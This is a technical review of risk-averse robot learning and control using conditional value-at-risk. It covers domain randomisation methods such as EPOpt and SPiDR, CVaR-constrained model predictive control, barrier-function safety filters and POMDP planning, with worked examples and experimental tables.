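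### EPOpt step by step

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this idea into a training method for neural-network policies. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters from the belief.
2. Run the current policy once with each set, for up to 1,000 time steps.
3. Sort the 240 returns and find the one at the α percentile.
4. Keep only the runs at or below it, which at α = 0.1 means 24 runs.
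5. Update the policy once, using only those runs.

The update used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each step may shift the action probabilities. The policy receives the robot's state but not the robot's parameters, so it has to work on every simulated robot.

The method becomes unstable if it starts with a small α. Early in training nearly every run is poor, and an update that mostly penalizes poor runs discourages the exploration needed to find good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore set α = 1 for the first 100 iterations and switched to the intended value for the next 100.

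EPOpt's update only approximates the CVaR gradient. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor subtract the threshold return from the return of each bad run, so their update makes the actions in every bad run less probable. EPOpt instead subtracts the output of a simple value function fitted only to the bad runs. That output is close to their average return, so the update makes the actions in the least bad runs more probable. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the method as approximate and report that it worked well in practice. When they removed the value function, performance collapsed soon after the switch to α = 0.1.

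### Results on a simulated hopper

Their main test robot was the hopper, a flat, one-legged body with three joints in the MuJoCo simulator. It earns reward for forward speed and for staying upright, and a run ends when it falls. The belief was a bell curve for each parameter, cut off at both ends:

| Parameter | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
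| Ground friction | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Foot joint damping | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Joint inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first test, only the torso mass varied. Three policies trained with plain TRPO on a single mass each (3, 6 and 9) fell over when the mass differed even slightly from the training mass. A policy trained with EPOpt at α = 0.1 on masses drawn from the bell curve around 6 hopped well over the whole range, with almost no loss of performance.

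In the second test, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied all four parameters and measured returns on a grid of parameter values. In this table, "single model" is a policy trained only on the mean parameters.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
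| α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

The row for α = 1 is plain domain randomisation, and it accounts for all of the gain in the mean. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean by 5% and more than doubles the 10th percentile. At α = 0.5 both low percentiles are slightly worse than at α = 1, so the benefit does not grow steadily as α falls. At α = 0.05 the 5th percentile barely improves and every other measure except the spread gets worse, probably because each update uses only 12 runs. The table gives one result per setting and no spread between repeated trainings, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

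The grid was probably a harsher test than the theory covers. If it spans the ranges evenly, it gives the corner where mass and friction are both extreme about 20 times the weight that the bell curves give it. At α = 0.1, the theory covers increases of up to 10 times.

In a third test, every hopper simulated in training had a torso mass of 6, while the other parameters varied. The EPOpt policy still tolerated a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had varied the mass. The dual form gives no guarantee for a mass such as 7, which had zero probability in training. Presumably a gait that survives odd friction and damping also survives some extra weight. The test compared EPOpt only with a policy trained on a single model, so it can't separate the effect of training on the tail from that of randomisation in general.

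### Bad robots and bad luck

Rajeswaran and colleagues' objective ranks simulated robots by their average return, but their algorithm runs each robot once and ranks the runs. A run can therefore be in the worst tenth because the robot was heavy or because chance lowered a good robot's return.

If the fast gait crosses 240 courtyards drawn from the belief above, about 12 crossings end in a fall, about eight in the 24 slippery courtyards and four in the 216 dry ones. The worst 24 runs are the 12 falls and 12 ordinary crossings, so the CVaR over runs is 110, compared with 77.6 over worlds. If every courtyard had the same 5% fall rate, there would be no model uncertainty. The CVaR over worlds would then be 29 at every α, but the CVaR over runs would still be 110.

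Ranking runs is more cautious than ranking worlds. Any reweighting of worlds within the budget is also a permitted reweighting of runs, so the CVaR over runs is at least as high as the CVaR over worlds, and it still protects against a wrong belief. But errors in the belief and errors about chance events within each world now share one budget. At α = 0.1, a belief that is wrong by a factor of five leaves a factor of two for errors about chance events. The extra caution can also change the decision. At α = 0.4, the fast gait's CVaR is 37.1 over worlds and 42.5 over runs, so ranking worlds selects the fast gait and ranking runs selects the slow one.

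Ranking worlds properly requires several runs in each. With the same 240 runs, a designer could test 24 worlds ten times each, but the worst tenth would be only two or three worlds. Mixing luck with differences between worlds probably did little harm on the hopper. MuJoCo is deterministic, and for the policy trained at α = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns on a given hopper was close to the average, so luck had little effect on the returns.

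The distinction matters more for a robot that can remember earlier crossings. Earlier, the plan with the lowest CVaR over two courtyards was to walk slowly after a clean crossing and fast after a fall, because a run with a fall was already among the worst. That plan assumed a known fall rate. If the robot does not know whether the stone is slippery, a fall raises the probability that it is from 10% to 64%. The fast gait's expected cost in the next courtyard then rises from 29 to about 58, so the robot should slow down after a fall.

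A policy that sees only the current state can't make this inference. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that under domain randomisation only policies with access to the history are complete in theory, though it too uses memoryless ones for simplicity. Bayesian reinforcement learning treats the unknown parameters as a hidden part of the state, so a planner can work out when testing the floor is worthwhile. Rajeswaran and colleagues considered that approach too hard to extend to large continuous control problems.

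### A limit on the tail instead of a tail objective

EPOpt discards nine runs in ten and does not reward good performance on ordinary robots. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, minimised the average cost over all simulated robots and required the CVaR to stay below a limit. Ying and colleagues later used the same scheme in CPPO, but without randomising the physics. The 2019 policies consisted of options, which are short skills with their own stopping rules, and a higher-level policy that picks among them.

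They compared the method with training on the average, training on the worst parameter values, and a version of EPOpt at α = 0.1. The robots were a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a hopper that had to get past a block of ice. They trained each robot under two distributions over its parameters, one a set of bell curves and the other with a rare extreme value. In the second, the half-cheetah's torso had a mass of 1 in 90% of draws and 13 in the rest. They set the CVaR limit to the best CVaR that any of the other methods had achieved, and the new method met it in at least 35 of 36 training runs in every case. It also had a better average than worst-case training and EPOpt.

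The hopper's behaviour explains the difference. When trained on the average, it ran with its torso bent far forward, which made the jump over the block easy at normal friction but made the hopper slip and fall at the rare low friction. With the CVaR limit, it kept its torso upright, and on slippery ground it stopped in front of the block instead of attempting the jump.

The derivation of the method makes the doubtful assumption that the parameters vary independently from one state to the next. Suppose a robot takes ten steps, and the slip probability is 0.02 in nine worlds out of ten and 0.32 in the tenth. If the probability stays fixed for the whole run, the worst tenth of runs averages at least 3.2 slips. If the simulator redraws it at every step, each step has a 5% chance of a slip and the worst tenth averages only 2.0. The mistake affects the tail but not the overall average, which is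 0.5 slips in both cases. The algorithm can avoid this by drawing one set of parameters for each run, an option that Hiraoka and colleagues describe.

### Trained adversaries

Instead of relying on random draws, a designer can train an opponent to look for conditions in which the policy fails. Pinto and colleagues proposed this approach in 2017 as robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which one network applies external forces to the simulated robot while the policy learns to withstand them. They describe the aim in terms of CVaR, but Godbout and colleagues object that the connection is only informal because no one can convert the maximum force into a value of α.

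Their own method, ACReL, restores the link by giving the adversary a budget of 1/α over the whole run. They tested it in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and one action in ten was random. At α = 0.04, ACReL learned a path closer to the reference path than a distributional critic did. At α = 1 and 0.01, both methods were slightly too cautious. Some of each method's ten training runs still produced poor policies after five million steps. The reference paths came from Chow and colleagues' method, which can miss the true optimum, so the comparison is approximate.

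The adversary used most of its budget at the start, where the agent stood next to the lava. In safe areas it made random actions less likely than normal, which built up budget for the approach to the goal. A gridworld is much simpler than a robot, though, and the convergence proof requires rewards and transitions to be convex, which contact with the ground rules out.

The diffusion model of Foffano and colleagues is another adversary that needs no list of uncertain parameters. They trained it on a single simulated robot with fixed physics, and returns dropped in some tests when the physics changed by an extreme amount. Returns on the unchanged robots, with one standard error, were as follows.

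| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diffusion | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | 3 days 20 hours |
| Same model, no adversary | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | 2 days 14 hours |
| Worst case over a parameter range | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | 2 to 3.5 hours |
| CPPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | 30 minutes |
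| PPO with domain randomisation | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | 30 minutes |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | 30 minutes |

The two diffusion methods ran on a data-centre graphics processor and the others on a laptop, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in times. CPPO did worse than PPO here on two of the three robots, although it did better on every robot in Ying and colleagues' own tests.

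The comparison puts domain randomisation at a disadvantage. Every method trained for 1.5 million simulated steps, in which the randomised hopper had to learn to handle any torso mass from 0.5 to 6.5. Doubling the steps did not help, but much longer training is practical. As and colleagues train PPO for 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Adversarial diffusion is attractive when data are scarce, but the table gives little evidence about whether it would beat well-trained randomisation on a robot that already has a fast simulator.

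The method is also less closely tied to CVaR than its derivation implies. The diffusion model generates stretches of ten time steps, each starting from a recorded state, and the budget of 1/α applies to each stretch separately. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the adversary could use this budget a hundred times, which moves the method from static CVaR towards nested CVaR.

### When every simulator is wrong in the same direction

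All of these methods assume that the trouble shows up somewhere in simulation. As and colleagues constructed a case where it does not. A robot takes one of two actions, and each leads either to a state that pays a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to one that pays nothing. The designers want the highest reward, subject to a limit on the average cost that allows a 60% chance of reaching the paying state. With a gap of 0.1 between the simulators and reality, the probabilities of reaching it are:

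| | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Second action | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Domain randomisation selects the first action, which just meets the limit in simulation and breaks it in reality, however small the gap between the two.

Taking the tail over runs helps, but taking it over simulators changes nothing because they all give the same result. The real probability of reaching the state that incurs the cost is at most 1.2 times the simulated one, so α = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, is enough. At that level, the CVaR of the cost corresponds to a probability of 0.72 for the first action and 0.6 for the second, and only the second meets the limit. EPOpt mixes luck and model error, which would be useful here even though it looked like a flaw.

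SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, keeps the plain average over simulated worlds and raises the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. They prove that the real cost of a policy is at most

$$\text{average simulated cost} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average distance between simulated and real next states}$$

where $L_C$ measures how steeply the expected future cost changes with the robot's state. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that turns one distribution of next states into the other.

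This bound measures model error as a distance, whereas the dual form measures it as a ratio of probabilities. For the robot that is 2% too heavy, the probabilities differed from the model's by a factor of about 3,000, but the distance is only 0.4 millimetres per second. The bound also allows for next states that the simulator never produces. Its weakness is that the multiplier can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, and $L_C$ is large for a robot about to fall.

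Computing the distance between simulation and reality requires real data, so SPiDR estimates it from how much simulators disagree. At each step it passes the same state and action to several simulators with different parameters, sums the variance of the next states they predict, and adds λ times this sum to the cost. The policy then avoids situations in which small changes to the physics lead to very different outcomes. Eight simulators were enough in the paper's tests, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

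SPiDR's safety theorem holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true error. This requires the real world to be close to the randomised simulators and λ to be large enough, and a designer cannot check either condition in simulation. If each simulator is also stochastic, the variance includes that randomness, so SPiDR mixes it with model uncertainty, much as EPOpt does.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical robots, running five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on the four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it on both. SPiDR's policies also scored better on the car task, because the plain domain randomisation policies drove fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount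 of reward when moved to hardware.

The method closest to CVaR in these trials was RAMU, by Queeney and Benosman, which applies a coherent risk measure to model uncertainty while the critic learns. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed all of them. RAMU used its default settings, and the two methods performed comparably on several simulated benchmark tasks, so the result is weak evidence against risk measures in general. It is stronger evidence that a limit met on average across randomised simulations may not hold on the robot.

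### Fitting the belief to real data

A wide belief makes the tail very pessimistic, and with SPiDR it can leave no policy that meets the limit. According to As and colleagues, the designer must then improve the simulator or learn safely on the real system. The original EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, includes a way to improve the belief. The robot makes one run with the current policy. The designer then draws many candidate sets of parameters and weights each by its prior probability and by the likelihood of the recorded run under those parameters. The designer fits a bell curve to the weighted candidates, and EPOpt trains again with this curve as the new belief.

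They tried this with a target hopper whose mass and friction were far from the centre of the initial belief. After five runs on the target, the policy could hop for a whole episode without falling. After 11 runs, it performed well and the belief was concentrated near the true parameters. Training from scratch on the target with TRPO would have taken more than 20,000 runs.

A short recording is enough to rule out a slightly wrong mass, which is why learning can be this fast and why small errors use up the perturbation budget.

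The speed is also a danger. The target in the experiment was a simulated hopper, so some setting of the parameters fitted it exactly. A physical robot has cable drag, flexible links and delays that no setting reproduces, so the fit can quickly narrow to the wrong values. Suppose it arrives at a torso mass of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the real robot behaves like one with a mass of 6.5. The belief gives masses that high a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and training on the worst tenth would raise this to at most about 3 in a million. Because the belief is so narrow, the resulting policy would be almost the same as one trained on the average.

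Drawing candidates also takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows, and it fails if the prior gives the true values almost no probability. In that case, Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest drawing candidates evenly over the whole range. They did this for the hopper, where it was manageable with two unknown parameters.

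## Tail risk in online planners and safety filters

A robot can plan its actions as it moves instead of relying on a policy trained in advance. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer takes the latest sensor readings, predicts the next few seconds with a model, searches for the best sequence of actions, sends the first action to the motors and starts again, often many times a second. Each new reading corrects some of the errors in the last prediction. MPC needs no training, but each search has to finish before the next action is due. The planners described here mostly keep an ordinary objective, such as staying close to a planned route, and use CVaR in a constraint that limits the risk of a collision.

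### How a limit on CVaR limits the probability of failure

Let $u$ be the robot's plan and $L(u)$ a loss that is positive if the plan fails. For collision avoidance, $L$ could be the required gap to an obstacle minus the actual gap. The most direct safety requirement is a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of failure, $P(L(u)>0)$, at or below α. Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Collision Avoidance Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe such constraints as intuitive but hard to compute with, because they are not convex. (A set of plans is convex if every blend of two plans in the set is also in the set.)

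Suppose a computer has sampled 20 equally likely futures for a robot in a passage. In one, a cart comes down the left side, and the robot must be at least 1 m right of the centre line. In another, the cart comes down the right side, and the robot must be at least 1 m left of the line. In the other 18, the cart stays away. At α = 0.05, a plan is allowed to fail in at most one of the 20 futures. The robot can therefore go left or right, but staying in the centre fails in two futures and is not allowed. The permitted plans form two separate sets, and a solver that improves a plan in small steps cannot cross from one to the other.

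The usual substitute is the requirement $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L(u)) \le 0$, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows why it is at least as strict. If the CVaR is at most 0, some threshold $w$ satisfies

$$w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(L-w)^+\right] \le 0$$

The second term is never negative, so $w$ cannot be positive. If $w$ is negative, every failure exceeds the threshold by more than $|w|$, so the average excess is at least $|w|\,P(L>0)$. The inequality limits the average excess to $\alpha|w|$. Dividing by $|w|$ gives $P(L>0) \le \alpha$. (If $w$ is 0, the average excess is also 0 and no failures occur.)

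The convexity follows from the same formula. A chance constraint counts failures, and the count jumps from 0 to 1 as a loss crosses zero. CVaR replaces the jump with a ramp that is 0 up to a loss of $w$, reaches 1 at a loss of zero and keeps rising. The ramp is never below the jump, so any plan that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. The ramp is also convex in the loss and never decreases, so the whole constraint is convex if the loss in each future is a convex function of the plan.

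The drawback is that no position in the passage meets the CVaR limit at α = 0.05, because the worst loss is at least 1 wherever the robot stands. A robot that follows this limit has to stop, although the chance constraint permits either side.

### A plan against twenty sampled futures

With $N$ sampled futures, the planner solves

$$\min_{u,\,w,\,s}\; J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \le 0, \quad s_i \ge L_i(u) - w, \quad s_i \ge 0$$

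Here $J$ is the ordinary cost of the plan, $L_i$ is the loss in future $i$, and $s_i$ is how far that loss exceeds the threshold. The solver chooses the threshold and the excesses along with the plan.

In an invented example, a person walks towards a robot that must keep a gap of 0.5 m. The plan $u$ is how far the robot swings aside, in metres, and a smaller swing is preferable. The person drifts 0.1 m towards the robot's side in 17 of 20 sampled futures, and 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 m in the other three. The loss in each future is 0.5 plus the drift minus $u$.

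| Requirement | Smallest swing | Futures with too small a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap at least 0.5 m | 0.70 m | 3 of 20 |
| Gap too small in at most 10% of futures | 0.90 m | 2 of 20 |
| CVaR of the loss at most 0, α = 0.1 | 1.40 m | 1 of 20 |
| Gap never too small | 1.60 m | 0 of 20 |

At a swing of 1.40 m the largest losses are 0.2, −0.2 and −0.5. With the threshold $w$ = −0.2, only the first loss exceeds it, by 0.4. The CVaR is then −0.2 + 0.4/(0.1 × 20) = 0, so the constraint just holds. The target failure rate was at most 10%, and the CVaR limit produced a rate of 5%.

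The CVaR limit also depends on how severe the worst drifts are. If the largest drift were 2.1 m instead of 1.1 m, the chance constraint would still accept a swing of 0.90 m, while the CVaR limit would require 1.90 m. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) objects that CVaR ignores everything below the tail threshold, and that planners usually have to approximate it by sampling. Both objections apply here, because the 18 mildest futures do not affect the required swing and one unusual sample can change it by half a metre.

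By the dual form of CVaR, the limit also gives some protection against a wrong prediction. The average gap stays at 0.5 m or more even if any future's true probability is up to ten times its probability in the sample. Collisions could still become common, because the robot collides in the future with the 1.1 m drift, which would happen half the time if it were ten times as likely.

### Model predictive control with CVaR collision constraints

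Hakobyan and Yang's robot first plans a route around the obstacles' initial positions by growing a tree of random paths. The MPC then follows this route while avoiding obstacles that move at random. For each obstacle and each predicted time step, the planner uses a set of recorded or simulated movements to limit the CVaR of how far the robot would intrude into the obstacle.

Because this loss is never negative, its guarantee differs from the one above. A CVaR of at most δ means the intrusion exceeds δ with probability at most α. This bound limits the probability of touching the obstacle to α only if the designer also models the obstacle as δ larger than it is.

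Their main concern is that a small sample can easily miss a rare movement. Their earlier paper, *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control Using CVaR-Constrained Optimization* (Hakobyan, Kim and Yang, 2019), treated the sampled movements as the true distribution, and very small samples often led the robot to break its risk limit. The 2020 method instead requires the CVaR limit to hold for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance θ of the sample.

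For a gap in metres, this raises the CVaR by at most θ/α. In the example with the approaching person, a radius of 0.05 m at α = 0.1 adds 0.5 m, so the swing grows from 1.40 to 1.90 m. In the worst case, an adversary that may move the 20 sampled futures by 0.05 m on average moves only the two worst, by 0.5 m each. This adversary can therefore create futures that were never sampled, whereas the adversary in the dual form can only make sampled ones more likely.

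The worst case covers infinitely many distributions, but a duality argument turns it into a finite, though large, problem. For a rectangular obstacle whose possible movements lie in a rectangle, each sample adds 17 auxiliary variables per obstacle and per time step, so 20 samples, two obstacles and ten steps need about 6,800. The problem is also nonconvex, because the robot can pass an obstacle on any side and the loss is therefore not a convex function of its position. For robots with linear dynamics, Hakobyan and Yang give an algorithm that still finds the best plan by dividing the possible solutions into regions and discarding those that cannot contain it.

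The controller was tested only in simulation, on a car-like vehicle and a simplified quadrotor. With few samples, the worst-case version avoided the moving obstacles, but the version that treated its samples as accurate did not. *Wasserstein distributionally robust risk-constrained iterative MPC for motion planning* (2023) builds on a scheme in which the robot repeats a task and learns from earlier attempts. The optimisation becomes cumbersome as the attempts accumulate, so the paper proposes approximations that need less computation.

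A planner that meets a risk limit now may be unable to meet it at the next step. To prevent this, Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022) tighten the constraints on later steps to leave room for disturbances. For distributions with a finite number of outcomes, they prove that if a plan within the limits exists now, one will also exist at the next step, and that the robot finishes its task in finite time. They treat CVaR as one of several coherent risk measures and illustrate the method in simulation.

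Both guarantees need samples or a distribution of the obstacles' movements. Robots often get these from a learned predictor, which can be wrong in ways that more samples do not correct. *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021), also by Hakobyan and Yang, starts from a Gaussian process, a regression method that attaches an error estimate to each prediction. For each robot position, it computes the worst-case CVaR of collision over distributions close to the prediction. A planner can then avoid positions where this value exceeds a limit. This was also a simulation study.

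### Sampling-based control on a race car

Constrained optimisation is difficult when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear, as when a car slides round a corner. According to the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), risk-aware planning for such systems is currently intractable without sampling. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a sampling method that simulates many random variations of the current plan on a graphics processor and averages them, giving far more weight to those with a low cost.

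Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022), in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, add a second layer of sampling. Each update goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random variations of the current sequence of controls.
2. Simulate each sequence with the vehicle's full dynamics and record its cost.
3. Simulate each sequence 300 more times with random disturbances, and estimate the CVaR from the worst of these runs.
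4. Raise the cost of every sequence whose CVaR exceeds a limit.
5. Average the sequences, weighted by cost, and execute the first control.

Each update takes 307,200 simulated runs, and one GPU completed 44.3 updates a second. The method only needs to simulate the dynamics and noise, so neither has to take a particular form. It applies the CVaR limit as a penalty on the cost, so a sequence that breaks the limit can still influence the average.

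Yin and colleagues tested the method on a physical 1/28-scale race car, driving ten laps of a track with each controller. The car hit obstacles or the track's edge 20.3 times per lap with ordinary MPPI and 9.0 times with the risk-aware version, at similar lap times. Both tests used the same car, the same track and the same kind of controller, so CVaR is the most likely cause of the improvement. However, the test covered only one small vehicle, and nine collisions a lap would be unacceptable for a full-sized one. Yin and colleagues also note that too strict a risk limit makes performance worse.

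### Filters that correct an action before the robot executes it

A safety filter takes the actions planned by another controller and changes only those that look dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter requires $\dot h + \kappa h \ge 0$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach an obstacle, but it has to slow down as $h$ shrinks. If an obstacle moves at random, $\dot h$ is random too, and a designer can require the CVaR of $\dot h + \kappa h$, here the average of its lowest values, to be at least zero. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames applied CVaR barrier functions to two-legged walking.

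Suppose a robot is 1 m from a person and κ is 1 per second. The person approaches at a normally distributed speed with a mean of 0.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. If the robot moves forward at speed $v$, $\dot h + \kappa h$ has a mean of 0.8 − $v$. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of a normal distribution is 2.06 standard deviations below its mean, so the filter allows at most 0.8 − 0.62 = 0.18 m/s. Using only the mean, it would allow 0.8 m/s. If the other controller commands 1 m/s, the filter sends the nearest permitted speed, 0.18 m/s, to the motors.

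*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this closed form, so its filter needs no samples. It predicts each obstacle's motion with three normal distributions, one for walking straight on and two for sudden sideways moves, and applies the CVaR limit to each distribution separately. Each limit is then a linear inequality in the action, and the filter solves a small quadratic program to find the permitted action closest to the requested one. A neural network, trained together with the filter, outputs the requested action, the risk level for each obstacle and an extra safety margin.

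In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to cross a 12 m square with 20 moving obstacles that did not avoid it. Each method ran for 500 episodes.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter without randomness | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| CVaR barrier filter, fixed risk level | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| CVaR barrier filter, rule for adapting the risk level | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Learned policy, no filter | 58.2% | 41.8% |
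| Learned policy, CVaR filter added after training | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Learned policy trained with a filter without randomness | 83.2% | 16.2% |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |

CVaR did not help the filters that worked without a learned policy. The differences among the first three rows are within the range expected by chance over 500 episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute these methods' failures to infeasibility. In a dense crowd, often no action satisfies every constraint, so the robot cannot avoid a collision.

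Much of DiffCVaR's lead may also come from its other parts. In a separate test, its network reached the goal in 80.4% of episodes without any filter, and in 84.8% with a fixed risk level and margin. The paper reports inconsistent times for DiffCVaR's successful trips, which average 6.9 seconds in the main comparison and 14.4 seconds in the separate test, so it is unclear how much time its caution adds.

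*Risk-Aware Robotics* calls constructing a barrier function for complex systems an open problem, even when risk is not considered. A circular robot among circular obstacles needs only a formula for distance, but a legged robot's safety depends on its balance, its contacts and the strength of its motors.

### Terrain risk off-road and underground

Off-road, the main danger to a robot is usually the ground. A robot in a cave sees the floor through dust and at a shallow angle, so it does not know how steep or loose a patch is until it arrives. *STEP* (Fan et al., 2021) treats the difficulty of crossing each patch as a random quantity. The system maps the terrain and its uncertainty, uses CVaR to assess the tail risk, and uses MPC to plan a path that satisfies the robot's dynamics and the risk limits.

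Suppose one patch of ground has an expected cost of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an expected cost of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the costs are normally distributed, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1.18 for the first patch and 1.68 for the second, so a robot that plans on CVaR chooses the first despite its higher expected cost. The robot also avoids ground it has seen poorly, because poor sensing widens the cost distribution. This uncertainty is epistemic, and the robot can reduce it by moving closer and looking again.

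Fan and colleagues tested STEP in simulation and then on physical wheeled and legged robots, in places that included an abandoned subway and a lava tube. A version of STEP that drew on its developers' experience in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground, adds quick recovery behaviours for failed plans and changes a four-legged robot's gait according to the risk. These field trials are stronger evidence than simulation that the system can handle real sensors and rubble. But the robots also had better maps, recovery behaviours and a capable planner, so the trials do not show how much CVaR contributed to their success.

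The risk of a whole path is harder to assess than that of one patch. If a path crosses ten patches with independent errors, each with an expected cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, adding up their CVaRs at α = 0.1 gives 27.5, but the CVaR of the total cost is only 15.5. Adding the CVaRs is equivalent to assuming that every patch turns out badly at once, much as nested CVaR does. The sum of 27.5 is correct if one cause, such as a miscalibrated laser scanner, makes all the patches turn out badly together.

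### Errors that repeat from step to step

Collision constraints have the same problem. Hakobyan and Yang limit the risk separately at each step of the plan. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of violating its limit, the chance of at least one violation is 40% if the steps are independent, 5% if they always fail together, and 50% if no two ever do. The constraints alone do not determine which case applies. A person who has started to veer probably continues to veer, so independence is a poor assumption.

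Wang and colleagues show that a whole run is safe with probability at least $(1-\beta)^K$, where $K$ is the number of steps and β the total risk permitted in each. The steps need not be independent, but each step's bound must hold given that the robot has been safe so far. In their experiments β was 0.5 and a step lasted 0.1 seconds, so for a 7-second trip the guaranteed probability is $0.5^{70}$, which is practically zero. Their sharper bound, with the risk divided evenly among three obstacles, gives about one in six million. The guarantee therefore does not explain the 97% success rate. Guaranteeing 95% safety over 70 steps would require a β of about 0.0007. With that β, the filter in the example with the approaching person would make the robot back away at 0.24 m/s.

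These bounds also all assume that the predicted distribution is right. Wang and colleagues give their simulated robot the true parameters of the obstacles' random motion to isolate the effect of the filter, but a physical robot would have to estimate them. If the standard deviation of the approaching person's speed is 0.6 m/s instead of 0.3, a robot moving at the permitted 0.18 m/s violates its safety condition 15% of the time, three times its planned limit. Frequent replanning doesn't average this error away, because a predictor that misjudges the person at one update will probably misjudge them at the next.

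One remedy is to use a worst-case distribution, as Hakobyan and Yang do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2023) applies this approach to barrier filters and tests it in simulation. The filter is difficult to compute because it has to solve one optimisation for the worst-case CVaR inside another for the action. Anushri Dixit's Caltech thesis instead corrects the prediction during the run. Her robot extrapolates each obstacle's recent movement and attaches an error band, which a statistical method called adaptive conformal inference recalibrates as new observations arrive. The method can handle obstacles whose behaviour changes over time, but it responds only after a prediction has been wrong.

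### Caution that keeps the robot from finishing

In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) measured the trade-off between avoiding collisions and making progress. They used simulated partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), tasks in which the robot is uncertain of its own state. The planner represents its belief about that state with 200 weighted guesses, called particles. Ordinary planners average the cost of an action over all the particles, so a few dangerous ones barely affect the choice. The new method averages only the worst fraction α, here 0.1, and then adds up these costs over future steps as usual, so a designer can use it with an existing planner by changing a single calculation. Pariente and Indelman tested it with two planners, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, which both search a tree of possible actions and observations.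 They allowed 4 seconds of computing per action and ran 500 episodes per setting.

In a pursuit task with two danger areas, each step inside one gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 with probability 0.1. These average to zero, so planning with the average cost does not discourage entering the areas. POMCPOW spent 4.03 steps per episode in them with the average cost and 0.04 with the tail cost, and it reached the goal in every episode under both costs.

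In another task, the robot had to push an object to a goal along a route that passes close to an obstacle, and the tail cost worked much less well:

| Planner | Collisions per episode | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PFT-DPW, average cost | 2.83 | 68% |
| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | 3.60 | 59% |
| PFT-DPW, CVaR of the immediate cost | 1.78 | 27% |
| POMCPOW, average cost | 2.79 | 64% |
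| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | 2.18 | 71% |
| POMCPOW, CVaR of the immediate cost | 1.66 | 33% |

With the tail cost, the robot collided about 40% less often than with the average cost. But it reached the goal only about half as often with POMCPOW and 40% as often with PFT-DPW, because it took detours or gave up. The tail cost therefore led to more collisions per goal reached, 6.6 compared with 4.2 for PFT-DPW and 5.0 compared with 4.4 for POMCPOW. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to choosing α = 0.1 on a task where progress and danger lie in the same place, and say that intermediate values of α would give results in between. However, POMCPOW with nested CVaR had fewer collisions and reached more goals than with the average cost, so caution does not always reduce progress, even on this task.

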